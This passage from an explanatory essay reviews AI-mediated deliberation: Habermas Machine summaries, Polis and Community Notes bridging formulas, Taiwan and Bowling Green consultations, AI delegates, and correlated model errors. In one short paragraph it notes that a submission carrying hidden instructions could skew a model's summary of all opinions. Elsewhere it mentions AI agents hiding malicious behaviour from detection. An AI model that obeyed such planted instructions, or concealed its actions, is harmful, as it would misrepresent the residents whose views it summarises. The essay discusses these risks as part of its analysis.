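The second objection has weakened the most. Tessler and colleagues estimate that the largest context windows grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, so 1,000 opinions now fit, but a million, at about 270 million tokens, still do not. The Habermas Machine uses one shared model for everyone, so it doesn't need the separate models that the first objection assumed. With 1,000 people and 16 drafts, it would have to make 16,000 predictions, which is a lot of computing but not impractical. No experiment has shown that the statements would still be good in a group that large.

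The other two questions now have partial answers. Working in stages gives better results than reading everything at once, at least for counting, and quality tends to fall as the text gets longer. Newer models and better ways of dividing the work have reduced this decline but not eliminated it.

A deeper objection is that nobody can verify that a language model gave every contribution equal attention, even if it was instructed to. Larger context windows don't solve this problem. Revel and Pénigaud also ask whether the political leanings models show when answering questions carry over into their summaries, which remains unclear.

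Having the model read all submissions together adds a security risk, because one submission with hidden instructions could affect the whole summary. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies this type of attack.

### Tracing a summary back to its sources

Beth Simone Noveck argued in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026) that condensing public comments also determines what institutions never see. She wants people to be able to trace a summary back to the evidence and challenge how it represents them.

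Asking the model to explain where a sentence came from is not enough. Revel and Pénigaud call this "highly precarious", because a model can invent an explanation as easily as an opinion. It is safer to have ordinary software record the sources. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a project that broke community feedback into 2,480 stories and experiences and gave each an identifier, so that readers of the AI-written narratives could find the original. Bertaglia and colleagues also record every passage their system skipped, so that anyone can check what was left out. They found that the most serious errors came before the text reached the model, for example when software converted a two-column document by reading straight across both columns.

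When opinions are summarised at several levels, the records have to link every level. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a memory system for AI coding agents that summarises old messages and then summarises the summaries. The software, rather than the model, attaches the original messages' identifiers to each summary, so the system can always retrieve the originals. Similar identifiers would let a resident trace the town's final statement back through her cluster's and her table's statements to her own words.

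Such links show which texts the model received, but not whether those texts influenced the statement. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes an untested way to check this. Software would divide the statement into clauses and find the contributions most similar in meaning to each one. It would then remove one of those contributions and have the model write the clause again. If the clause changed, the contribution had probably influenced it. Participants could ask what their contributions had affected, and anyone could ask why a clause was included.

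Testing a contribution's influence by removing it works best when the contribution is unique. If 40 residents all complained about the bass, removing one complaint would change nothing, so each of the 40 would appear to have had no influence. The software would have to remove all similar contributions together and report the group's influence.

Zaghouani would also let each participant challenge at least three clauses per round, with extra challenges for people from under-represented groups. In a town of a million, that allows more than three million challenges per round, which would also need to be summarised.

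### Critics and checks at each level

Tessler and colleagues suggest using a second AI to criticise the first one's summary. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people found more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques.

A critic can look for invented opinions by searching for a source for each sentence of a summary. Looking for missing opinions takes longer because the critic has to compare every opinion with the summary, but it is feasible even for a large city. The small scoring model in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* takes about 0.03 seconds per opinion, so it could check a million in a little over eight hours. Because it agrees only moderately with human ratings, it is more useful for flagging comments that a person should read than for certifying that a summary is fair.

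Using a different model as the critic would be sensible, because a copy of the model that wrote the summary may overlook the same things. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, groups of different AI models became more accurate by deliberating on tasks that included detecting hidden malicious behaviour by an AI agent. Groups of copies of the same model did not benefit.

Hierarchical aggregation also makes it easier for people to do some of the checking themselves. A resident can read the ten opinions from her table, the ten table statements from her cluster, the ten cluster statements and the final result. If statements average 120 words, she would read about 4,500 words in 18 minutes, compared with 13 hours for all 1,000 opinions. With a million people and six levels, the reading would still take about half an hour. This would let her check every step between her own opinion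 and the result, but not the steps at other tables.

Few people will do even that much. If each person has a 5% chance of checking their own table's statement, about 60% of ten-person tables will have nobody checking. An independent auditor could fill part of the gap by checking a random sample. With a million people at 100,000 tables, if 5% of the statements were seriously wrong, an auditor who checked 59 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. But if only one statement was wrong, the auditor would almost certainly miss it. If that statement left out the resident whom the noise makes ill, she would probably have to notice the omission herself, and someone would have to be obliged to respond when she reported it.

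## Agreement across opposed camps: evidence from large platforms

Summaries are hard to check partly because they start from long comments in people's own words. Some of the largest online consultations avoid this by having people vote on one another's short statements. Software can count these votes exactly and look for statements supported across camps that usually disagree, not just those with the most support overall.

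Suppose 500 music fans and 500 light sleepers vote on two statements about the venue.

| Statement | Music fans in favour | Light sleepers in favour | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The venue may open late once it has soundproofed the building | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The venue may open late without conditions | 95% | 25% | 60% |

The totals are the same, but a majority in each camp supports the first statement, while three-quarters of the light sleepers reject the second. One simple score multiplies the two camps' approval rates, which gives 0.36 for the first statement and 0.24 for the second. Mobilising one side does little to raise such a score. If another 500 fans with the same views join the vote, total support for late opening without conditions rises to 72%, but that statement's score stays at 0.24. This criterion favours statements that both camps accept, unlike a proportional slate,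 which would give each camp a statement of its own.

### How Polis sorts voters into groups

The best-known tool of this kind is Polis, an open-source platform that dates from 2012. The convener, which is the organisation running a consultation, writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to one another.

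*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 of these conversations. The median one had 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes, and most people voted in a single session of a few minutes. The largest had 33,547 participants. Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement, held it in 2018 to ask early supporters what the movement should stand for.

Polis turns the votes into groups as follows:

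1. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty, and it fills each one with the average vote on that statement.
2. It finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most and places everyone on a flat map.
3. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups of near neighbours.
4. It looks for statements that people are likely to approve of both inside and outside each group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives the technical name for this, "group informed consensus".

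Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, notes that the method used to draw the map was not designed for yes-or-no data, and doubts that the standard way of grouping people is sound for supporting deliberation. The number of groups also depends on the software. Polis always looks for at least two, so it can split people into camps even when they broadly agree. It reported exactly two groups in three-quarters of the conversations. When Gelauff regrouped people using only their final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations.

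The software also decides which statements people see. Its intended rule gives each statement this weight:

[(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *a* is roughly the share of voters who agreed, *p* is roughly the share who passed, *E* is the statement's distance from the centre of the map and *S* is its number of votes. The last factor gives new statements extra weight. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected, if *E* is the same for both. People therefore see widely supported statements more often. Of the statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author, 82% drew more agreement than disagreement, though Gelauff can't tell how much of this the rule caused.

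*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a search for consensus should also consider how salient each issue is, because the most widely approved points may be less relevant. For example, almost every neighbour would agree that the street should be pleasant to live in, but this doesn't help anyone choose a closing time.

A resident with an unusual problem can still go unnoticed. Conveners rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted. Many of these may have been duplicates or off topic, but Polis doesn't tell participants what happened to their statements, so they couldn't object. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of the statements available. Tessler and colleagues observe that the votes also leave out people's reasons.

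Gelauff cites one randomised trial of how well the results represent people. Participants in a nationally representative sample compared Polis's summary with one from a social choice method, and felt better represented by the social choice summary.

### The Community Notes formula

Community Notes, which X (formerly Twitter) launched publicly in 2021 as Birdwatch, looks for agreement across camps without dividing people into groups. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. The model in *Birdwatch* (2022) predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

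predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is a general mean, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater term, which reflects how lenient this person is.
- *i*ₙ is the note term, which reflects how helpful the note seems after the model has accounted for everything else.
- *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is the viewpoint product. It is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

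The software chooses the values that best fit the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), the penalty is five times as heavy for the rater and note terms as for the viewpoint values. The model therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible. X shows a note publicly if its note term is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if the term is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

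Suppose eight music fans and two light sleepers rate two notes on a post about the venue. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The fans have a viewpoint of +1 and the light sleepers −1, the general mean is 0.3, and nobody is more lenient than anyone else. Ignoring the penalty, the model gives these values:

| Note | Fans who find it helpful | Light sleepers who find it helpful | Overall | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
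|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | −0.125 | 0.575 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for a fan and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for a light sleeper, which matches their ratings. Both notes have 80% support, but only note B reaches 0.40.

However, the formula does not require equal support from both camps. When the camps are equally far from the middle, the note term is the average of their approval rates minus the general mean. In this example, approval rates of 60% and 60% would give a note term of 0.3, as would 95% and 25%. The high threshold ensures some support from each side. To reach 0.40 here, a note needs an average approval of 70%, so at least 40% of each camp must find it helpful even if the other camp is unanimous.

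*Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X's version gives each person and each note only one viewpoint number, "to avoid overfitting". Such a model can't fully represent a dispute among three camps, one wanting quiet, one music and one cash, because each camp disagrees with the other two about something different. An organised group could also use fake accounts that imitate an opposing camp's ratings.

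*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that notes scoring below 0.40 stay hidden, so a note can be accurate and still go unpublished. In the example, a note that every light sleeper rejects can't score above 0.2, so if a camp rejects every correction on some subject, readers won't see any. That may be an acceptable drawback in a fact-checking system, since the rule also keeps out one-sided notes. But if the town used the same rule to choose between proposals for the venue and none reached the threshold, early closing would continue, which is the outcome the light sleepers wanted.

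### Taiwan's consultation on Uber

The most famous use of Polis is vTaiwan, a series of online and face-to-face consultations on national laws. It came out of the mass protests of Taiwan's Sunflower Movement in 2014, which led the government to ask civic technologists for a way to consult the public on a large scale. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, officials from the agencies that could change policy had to take part.

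Its first test, in the summer of 2015, was about UberX, in which drivers carry passengers in their own cars. About 3,000 people took part over four weeks, and the points they agreed on helped set the agenda for a live-streamed public meeting, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. A published data set of the conversation, *UberX 自用車載客*, contains 197 statements.

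*How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* reports that one statement had 95% support across all groups, even though people disagreed about Uber. It asked the government to use the opportunity to make the taxi industry improve its management and quality control, so that passengers would get the same quality of service as with Uber. Polis's later practice of favouring agreeable statements can't explain this result, because it had not yet begun in 2015.

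They still had to settle the terms on which Uber could operate. In December 2016, lawmakers raised the maximum fine affecting Uber's operations from T$150,000 to T$25 million, which the company called a "rushed decision, taken without consultation" (Fortune, 2016). The transport ministry later drew up new rules, known as regulation 103-1. When it was suggested that Uber become a taxi dispatch operator, the company replied in *Service Continues* that it had "no plans to become a taxi operator". In May 2019, nearly four years after the consultation, a Taipei Times editorial was still criticising the government for siding with the taxi industry (Taipei Times, 2019).

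The software may have hidden possible compromises. *Sorting a Public?* found that the algorithm sorted people into supporters and opponents of Uber, although their comments suggested more nuanced positions and room for dialogue.

The Computational Democracy Project puts total participation in vTaiwan at more than 200,000, but individual consultations can be small. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that in December 2024, 104 people voted online about AI regulation and 44 attended a workshop. Polis divided the online voters into five groups, the most it allows, averaging about 21 people each.

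### A million votes in Bowling Green

In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding Warren County used Polis to plan for 2050, when the county might have as many as 200,000 residents. In 33 days, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes, according to the official report, *We Asked. You answered*. WNKY's *What Could BG Be?* reports 3,940 unique ideas. Participants averaged 131 votes each, so a typical participant saw only a small fraction of the ideas. Moderators removed many submissions, mainly because they repeated others. Shortly before the end, about 3,500 of 5,500 remained, according to *BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025). Google's AI model Gemini then sorted the ideas by topic and helped summarise them.

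Residents agreed on many issues. Doug Gorman, the county's top elected official, told the Bowling Green Daily News that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. The official report also lists pavements, grocery stores, flood protection and less traffic on Scottsville Road among the widely shared wishes.

Much of this was probably never in dispute. In an earlier Polis conversation in the same town, more than 2,000 people cast nearly a quarter of a million votes. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* says they were divided over issues such as immigration and LGBTQ rights, but mostly wanted to discuss things they agreed on, including traffic and local development. In 2025 participants agreed about traffic again, while a "Fairness Ordinance", a local law against discrimination, was still among the questions Horowitz listed. Knowing that most people want less traffic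 can help a planner choose priorities, but the conversations did not settle the issues that divided the town.

The consultation wasn't binding. Volunteers were to use the results to make recommendations to the county in late 2025. The data also went to more than 100 partner organisations, including the city and the local university, and an organiser told the WKU Herald that each group might use it differently.

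About one resident in ten took part, which is a lot for a public consultation but leaves out most of the town. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, writes that the participants' demographics "closely mirrored the community". But according to the official report, the project stored no demographic data, so its records can't confirm this.

### Larger exercises in 2026

California's digital democracy programme, Engaged California, first addressed the Los Angeles fires of 2025. More than 3,000 affected residents received invitations, and participants left over 2,500 comments and cast 3,977 votes on policy options, according to the state's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. The exercise produced 19 recommendations and an action plan for rebuilding. Lukensmeyer puts participation in the first phase at "tens of thousands", which is hard to reconcile with the state's figures. In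 a second exercise, more than 1,400 state employees suggested ways to make government more efficient. The team that analysed their comments decided not to rank the ideas, and said in *How we used AI* that this was the right choice for its data.

In May 2026, California opened the programme to all residents and asked them what the state should do about AI. It published its report in October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the themes with the most support: accountability for AI companies, protection of people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and rules for safe use. The recommendations are meant to guide policy, so it is too early to judge their effect. Themes this broad leave the hardest questions open, such as how much a company should pay and for which harms.

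We the People, a national project, recruited participants more systematically. The polling organisation Napolitan Institute and Google's Jigsaw unit brought together 2,409 Americans, including at least five from every congressional district, to discuss freedom and equality. In April 2026, the institute published a declaration of 27 ideals that it found Americans share, as Power 107's *AI polling* reports. The percentage of participants who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40% to 68%, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?*.

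That is a large increase, but without a comparison group it's unclear how much of it was due to the AI. People can also share an ideal without agreeing on a policy, as they can when they endorse a vaguely worded group statement.

### Camps that don't take part

Scoring proposals by each camp's approval rate can correct for unequal turnout. If 900 fans and 100 light sleepers vote, both camps get the same weight. But this only works if those 100 are typical of the light sleepers. If only the angriest of them vote, a compromise that most light sleepers would accept can look as if their whole camp rejects it.

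If no light sleepers take part, the platform can't detect their camp. Polis will still divide the voters into at least two groups, perhaps fans of loud music and fans of quieter music, and may report a consensus between them. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) makes the general point that better analysis can't make participants more representative.

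The same article describes a tool from the Dutch company Dembrane that has supported peacebuilding initiatives in Northern Ireland. People record small-group conversations on their phones, and the AI identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so they can correct its interpretation. This could help people from hostile communities make sure they have been understood. Dembrane's figures of almost 3,000 projects and 6,000 recorded hours measure how much people talked, not whether any conflict ended. The United Nations has held large online dialogues in Libya and Yemen, where even a representative group of civilians could not order the armed factions to stop fighting.

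### What happened after people agreed

Conversations with thousands of participants on these platforms have repeatedly produced statements that people in different groups support. A member of the team behind Voxit, a Finnish platform built on Polis, says in *Voxit polling platform launches European collaboration* that it lets decision-makers move faster "on issues where agreement already exists". The evidence that such consultations end disputes is much weaker, partly because most only advise decision-makers.

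Governments often do little with the advice. Leighninger's *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (2026) reviews more than three decades of deliberative processes and finds that even excellent ones often produce recommendations that "quietly go nowhere". Kangro's *The Impact of Deliberative Participation in Central and Eastern Europe* draws on interviews with 26 people about climate and energy consultations in Estonia and Poland. It finds that the consultations had more effect on how people thought and on organisations' skills than on decisions. Consultations were more closely linked to action when local authorities had commissioned them, but local authorities have the least power to make large changes.

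Residents of Fort Collins, Colorado, had fought for years over 165 acres of public land where a stadium once stood. Lukensmeyer describes how the city council asked 20 randomly chosen residents to study the problem for 30 hours. They proposed a mixture of recreation, restored habitat, outdoor learning and cultural spaces, which none of the organised groups had suggested. One group still wanted a single use for the land and collected enough signatures to put its own plan to a public vote. The council put the residents' plan on the same ballot, and the voters backed it. Deliberation had produced a new proposal, but it took a binding vote to choose between the plans because the single-use campaign had never agreed to give up its own.

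## AI delegates that take part for absent people

The 20 residents of Fort Collins each spent 30 hours deliberating about one piece of land, which nobody could do for every decision that affects them. Even at 15 minutes per Habermas Machine session, someone who joined 200 sessions a year would spend 50 hours on them. An AI mediator can read a million opinions, but people still have to write them, read the result and come back when it changes.

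An AI delegate, which states opinions or votes on behalf of a particular person, could do this work for them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* argues for using delegates where people now have no say because involving them would take too many resources, such as when a tenants' committee decides on a rent increase. An imperfect delegate may be better than nothing there, even if it is worse than having the tenant attend.

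There is some evidence that delegates can learn more than a person's party loyalty. Gudiño-Rosero used data from volunteers who chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others better than a rule that always picked the policy of the candidate closest to the volunteer's political orientation. This rule is fairly easy to beat, since few people agree with one candidate about everything.

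### What counts as faithful representation

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define faithful representation by its result: the group should reach the outcome it would have reached with the person present. A delegate doesn't have to copy a resident's spelling or style, which make no difference to the venue's closing time. But it has to get right whatever does make a difference, including over several rounds of discussion. They measure failure as

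the largest gap, over all the decision procedures considered, between people's expected payoffs with delegates and without them

where a payoff is how much a person would like the outcome.

Jarrett and colleagues tested this on records of 1,662 discussions from the Habermas Machine project, with 2,290 people in groups of three to five. The delegates wrote only the critiques of each group's draft statement. Each delegate worked from the person's opinion on the question and what that person had written about other questions. The researchers trained the delegates on 1,332 discussions. In the other 330, they replaced real critiques with the delegates' versions, and the mediator revised the statements in response.

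When trained delegates supplied the critiques, the revised statements scored about as well for the people the delegates replaced as statements based on those people's real critiques. Untrained models did clearly worse. Delegates given only the draft and a person's opinion and demographics were much worse at predicting that person's critiques than delegates given the person's other writing.

However, the scores came from a model that predicts agreement, and no human rated the results. The people also weren't really absent, because each had already written an opinion on the question. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the delegates for simulations, not to replace human accountability.

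The definition also becomes very easy to satisfy in a large group. An AI judge found that replacing one person's critique made little difference to the revised statement, even when an untrained model wrote the replacement. The mediator also tended to disregard unusual critiques. In a town of a million, hardly anyone changes the outcome alone, so a delegate that voted at random would usually satisfy the definition. The definition is more useful if the town applies it to all the delegates together, or to all the light sleepers' delegates.

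An accurate delegate would also have to reproduce choices that conflict with a person's stated views. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave an AI model the policy preferences of 6,022 German voters and had it recommend a party to each. For a slim majority, the model chose a party closer to those preferences than the one they supported. Some may have been poorly informed, while others may have had reasons that the survey missed. For example, a resident who wants quiet might still vote for late opening because her brother plays in the band.

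### How Habermolt works

*Habermolt* describes a public platform on which delegates discuss questions and choose a group statement:

1. The delegate interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file, its memory.
2. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those on which it judges that it knows the user well enough. It writes a short opinion from memory, without asking the user.
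3. It reads the other opinions and can propose a group statement.
4. It ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner.
5. When someone adds a statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Delegates can move it up or down the next time they run.
6. Users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. A weekly email shows them something their delegate did that an AI judge considers likely to misrepresent them.

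Users can also send their delegate to a particular discussion, after it interviews them about the topic. By May 2026, the platform had 159 delegates, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

Opinions written from memory tended to sound alike. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, opinions within a discussion averaged 0.745 when written from memory and 0.649 when written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

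Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the people who gave those interviews may already have had unusual views. Similar opinions can be accurate if the users really agree, but it is unlikely that two-thirds of them would have started with the same four words.

### Representative or specific

The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using opinions from ten discussions. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, read each delegate's profile and opinion and decided whether a statement represented that delegate better than a baseline, which a single model had written from all the opinions. The judges rated how specific each statement was as well. A statement scored 2 if it gave a general direction, such as "the venue should limit its noise", and 4 if it required someone to do something definite, with at least one binding detail, such as "the owner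 must soundproof the back wall by March".

| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT / Claude) | Specificity from 1 to 5 (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes a statement | baseline | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model writes, with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The judges most often matched the delegates to statements from the platform's own method, but those statements were vague. The most specific statements matched less often, probably because precise wording tends to lose support.

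But the size of the trade-off is very uncertain. The GPT judge preferred the specific statement for only 26% of delegates, while the Claude judge preferred it for 87%, nearly as high as the Claude judge's figure for the platform's method. The percentages also exclude cases where a judge changed its answer when the order of the two statements was switched. No users took part in the comparison, so it's unclear which judge was closer to what they would have said.

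The researchers suggest having a model make the winning statement more specific. But if the model added a deadline and a budget for the soundproofing, the delegates would have to rank the new version too, because nobody would have endorsed those details yet.

### Users rarely corrected their delegates

Of 91 users whose delegates submitted an opinion through the platform, only eight revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything. A binding decision about the venue would probably get more attention.

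Users made few corrections. They toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure, and added positions the delegate had left out. One complained, "I don't even know what this is saying." Another gave up after the delegate accepted their historical objection but kept the conclusion they objected to.

Correcting the delegate's memory changes only what it writes in future. If it has already misrepresented a resident in 50 discussions, she has to find and correct the error in each one herself. A delegate that takes part in more discussions saves people more time, but it can also leave them more errors to correct.

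### Why shared errors defeat large numbers

In a large town, one delegate's overestimate of a resident's tolerance for noise can offset another's underestimate, but only if the delegates' mistakes are independent. If all the delegates use a model that overestimates how willing people are to compromise, most of them will err in the same direction.

Suppose *n* delegates each estimate how their resident would rate late opening. Each error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation *c*. The variance of the average error is then

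(1/*n*²) × [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*σ²]
= σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*c*] / *n*

If *n* delegates make independent errors, each with variance σ², the average of their errors has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has a positive correlation *c*, averaging the *n* delegates reduces the variance only as much as averaging *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*c*] independent ones. This number approaches 1/*c* as *n* grows. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation for yes-or-no votes.

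| Number of delegates | Worth if *c* = 0.01 | Worth if *c* = 0.1 | Worth if *c* = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.6 |

If the delegates' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million delegates is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. If each delegate is typically off by 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, their average will typically be off by 6.3 points, compared with 0.02 if their errors were independent. Suppose the town opens the venue late if the average rating is above 50, and the true average is 47. The delegates would then have nearly a one in three chance of getting the decision wrong.

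Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the limits on what dependent sources can add tend to be "remarkably low". *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports the same weakness in majority votes. Its approximation implies that if a million delegates each have a 60% chance of judging correctly whether soundproofing will work, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the majority will be right only about 74% of the time.

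The 0.1 is an illustration, because the correlation between real delegates' errors in a dispute like this is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model people's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict what the same people would say in 19 new studies, which averaged about 700 participants each. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the predictions and the real answers was only 0.20. The predicted averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error of a random sample of ten people.

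The predictions also varied less than people's real answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed most of this data and found that the typical spread of the predictions was 63% of the real spread. They argue that such models look accurate mainly because they predict the average answer to each question. In the venue case, this narrower spread would make light sleepers seem less desperate than they are, even if the delegates got the town's average right.

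### Fresh interviews and varied models

A delegate could learn more from one direct question about the venue than from hundreds of questions about the resident's personality. In another data set, people answered the same questions twice, which let Ahn and colleagues separate stable opinions from random changes. The model recovered about a tenth of what was stable and particular to a person's view of a question, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%. On questions about support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter.

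Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, interviewed 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about giving hiring priority to domestic applicants. A model given the transcripts predicted their positions on one proposal per topic with an average accuracy of 82%. That is encouraging, but the interviewer had asked them directly how they felt about these issues. A delegate would be most useful for predicting reactions to revised proposals, and the study did not test the model's accuracy on those.

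Interviews also take up some of the time that delegates are supposed to save, and the questions can influence the answers. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent may lean towards the ban after a question about children's mental health, but against it after a question about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

Delegates that run on different models may still make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another, and found an average error correlation of 0.39. Together, the nine were worth about two independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose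 the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

The correlation may be lower for delegates than in these tests, because each delegate has to answer for a different person, while the tests gave every model the same question. But on Habermolt, opinions from delegates that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were as similar to one another (0.747) as those written from memory on the platform.

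### Confirmation before important votes

Forethought suggests that a delegate should check with the person when a matter is important and the delegate isn't confident that it knows their view. This would catch some mistakes, but a delegate can be confident and wrong, and a bias in the underlying model could make many delegates wrong in the same way. Requiring the person to confirm every binding vote would be safer.

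The town would then have to decide what to do about people who don't reply. Counting their delegates' votes anyway would bring back the shared errors, and leaving them out would create the same problem as low turnout in any other vote. Delegates could also exaggerate on their users' behalf, like the agents that would bargain over money, and one person could send several delegates.

A random sample of residents could check the delegates more cheaply. If 1,000 residents rate late opening themselves, the town can compare their answers with their delegates' predictions and correct the average for everyone. Gudiño-Rosero found that adding a model's predictions to a random sample gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. The gain depends on the correlation *r* between predictions and real answers. At best, *n* real answers become worth about

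*n* / (1 − *r*²)

With the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, the million delegates would add little to the sample, making 1,000 answers about as informative as 1,040. With a correlation of 0.8, they would make 1,000 answers as informative as nearly 2,800.

### Delegates that only issue invitations

A more limited delegate would only predict which disputes a person would want to join, and the person would still speak and vote for themselves. Suppose 300 local disputes a year affect a resident, and she would care about ten of them. If her delegate suggests 20, including eight of those ten, she could take part in all 20 in five hours, at 15 minutes each. Joining all 300 would take 75 hours.

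Mistakes are less harmful here, because an unnecessary invitation takes a few minutes of her time but doesn't misrepresent her views. The delegate also needs much less information about her. Given that she works nights and lives next to the venue, it can guess that she would want to hear about a proposal for late opening, even without information about the ventilation shaft that carries the bass into her flat. She can then tell the mediator about the shaft herself.

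Habermolt's delegates already choose which discussions to join, but the researchers did not measure the quality of those choices. If the delegates share a model that underestimates how much tenants care about noise, tenants all over town will get fewer invitations, and the mediator may conclude that few of them object. The town could check for this by also inviting some people at random and seeing whether those the delegates would have left out want to take part.

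## When a collective decision may bind those who reject it

Even if everyone affected were invited and took part, some people would reject the result. Suppose the town appoints a collective arbitrator, which orders late closing with soundproofing (S), and one light sleeper thinks the order is a mistake. If it binds her, she loses her legal claim to early closing and has to let builders into her flat to replace the windows. Compulsion may well produce a larger total gain than voluntary bargaining, because no holdout can block the deal. Showing that anyone has the right to compel her requires a further argument.

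If the arbitrator has authority, people must comply with its order because it made the order, even if they still think the order is wrong. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff denied that such a duty can exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people have a duty to act on their own moral judgement, and that obeying an order merely because it is an order violates that duty. Most theorists think an authority can be legitimate under certain conditions, though they disagree about which.

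"Legitimate" also has a descriptive meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* traces to the sociologist Max Weber. In this sense, a regime is legitimate if the people living under it believe in it. Residents might accept an AI arbitrator's orders because they assume a machine has no favourites. That belief would make them easier to govern even if it were false.

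### Consent to the procedure

Commercial arbitration relies on consent. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody is naturally subject to another person's commands.
2. People can give up part of this freedom by agreeing in advance to accept a decision.
3. Everyone in the dispute has made such an agreement.

The third premise is false in the venue case, since the residents never signed anything. John Locke, who defended the first two, tried to fill this gap by arguing that people who stay in a territory and benefit from its laws have tacitly consented to obey them. David Hume replied that we might as well say that a man carried onto a ship against his will consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea.

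Consent can still be binding when refusing would have serious consequences, since people who buy health insurance out of fear still owe the premiums. But the philosopher A. John Simmons counts silence as consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how to object, and objecting is neither difficult nor seriously harmful to them. An arrangement that people can reject only by moving house fails this test. An AI mediator could make objecting easy by emailing every resident and treating silence as agreement. However, the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer points out that whoever proposes the terms also needs standing to do so. A chairman can treat a board's silence as agreement to a meeting date, but a window washer who proposes the same date cannot. The mediator would likewise need some authority already before it could gain more from residents' silence.

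David Estlund suggests instead that a refusal may have no force when refusing is plainly wrong, just as consent to something seriously immoral has none. This might apply to a neighbour who sleeps through the music and refuses to agree unless paid, but hardly to someone the music keeps awake.

### A fair procedure

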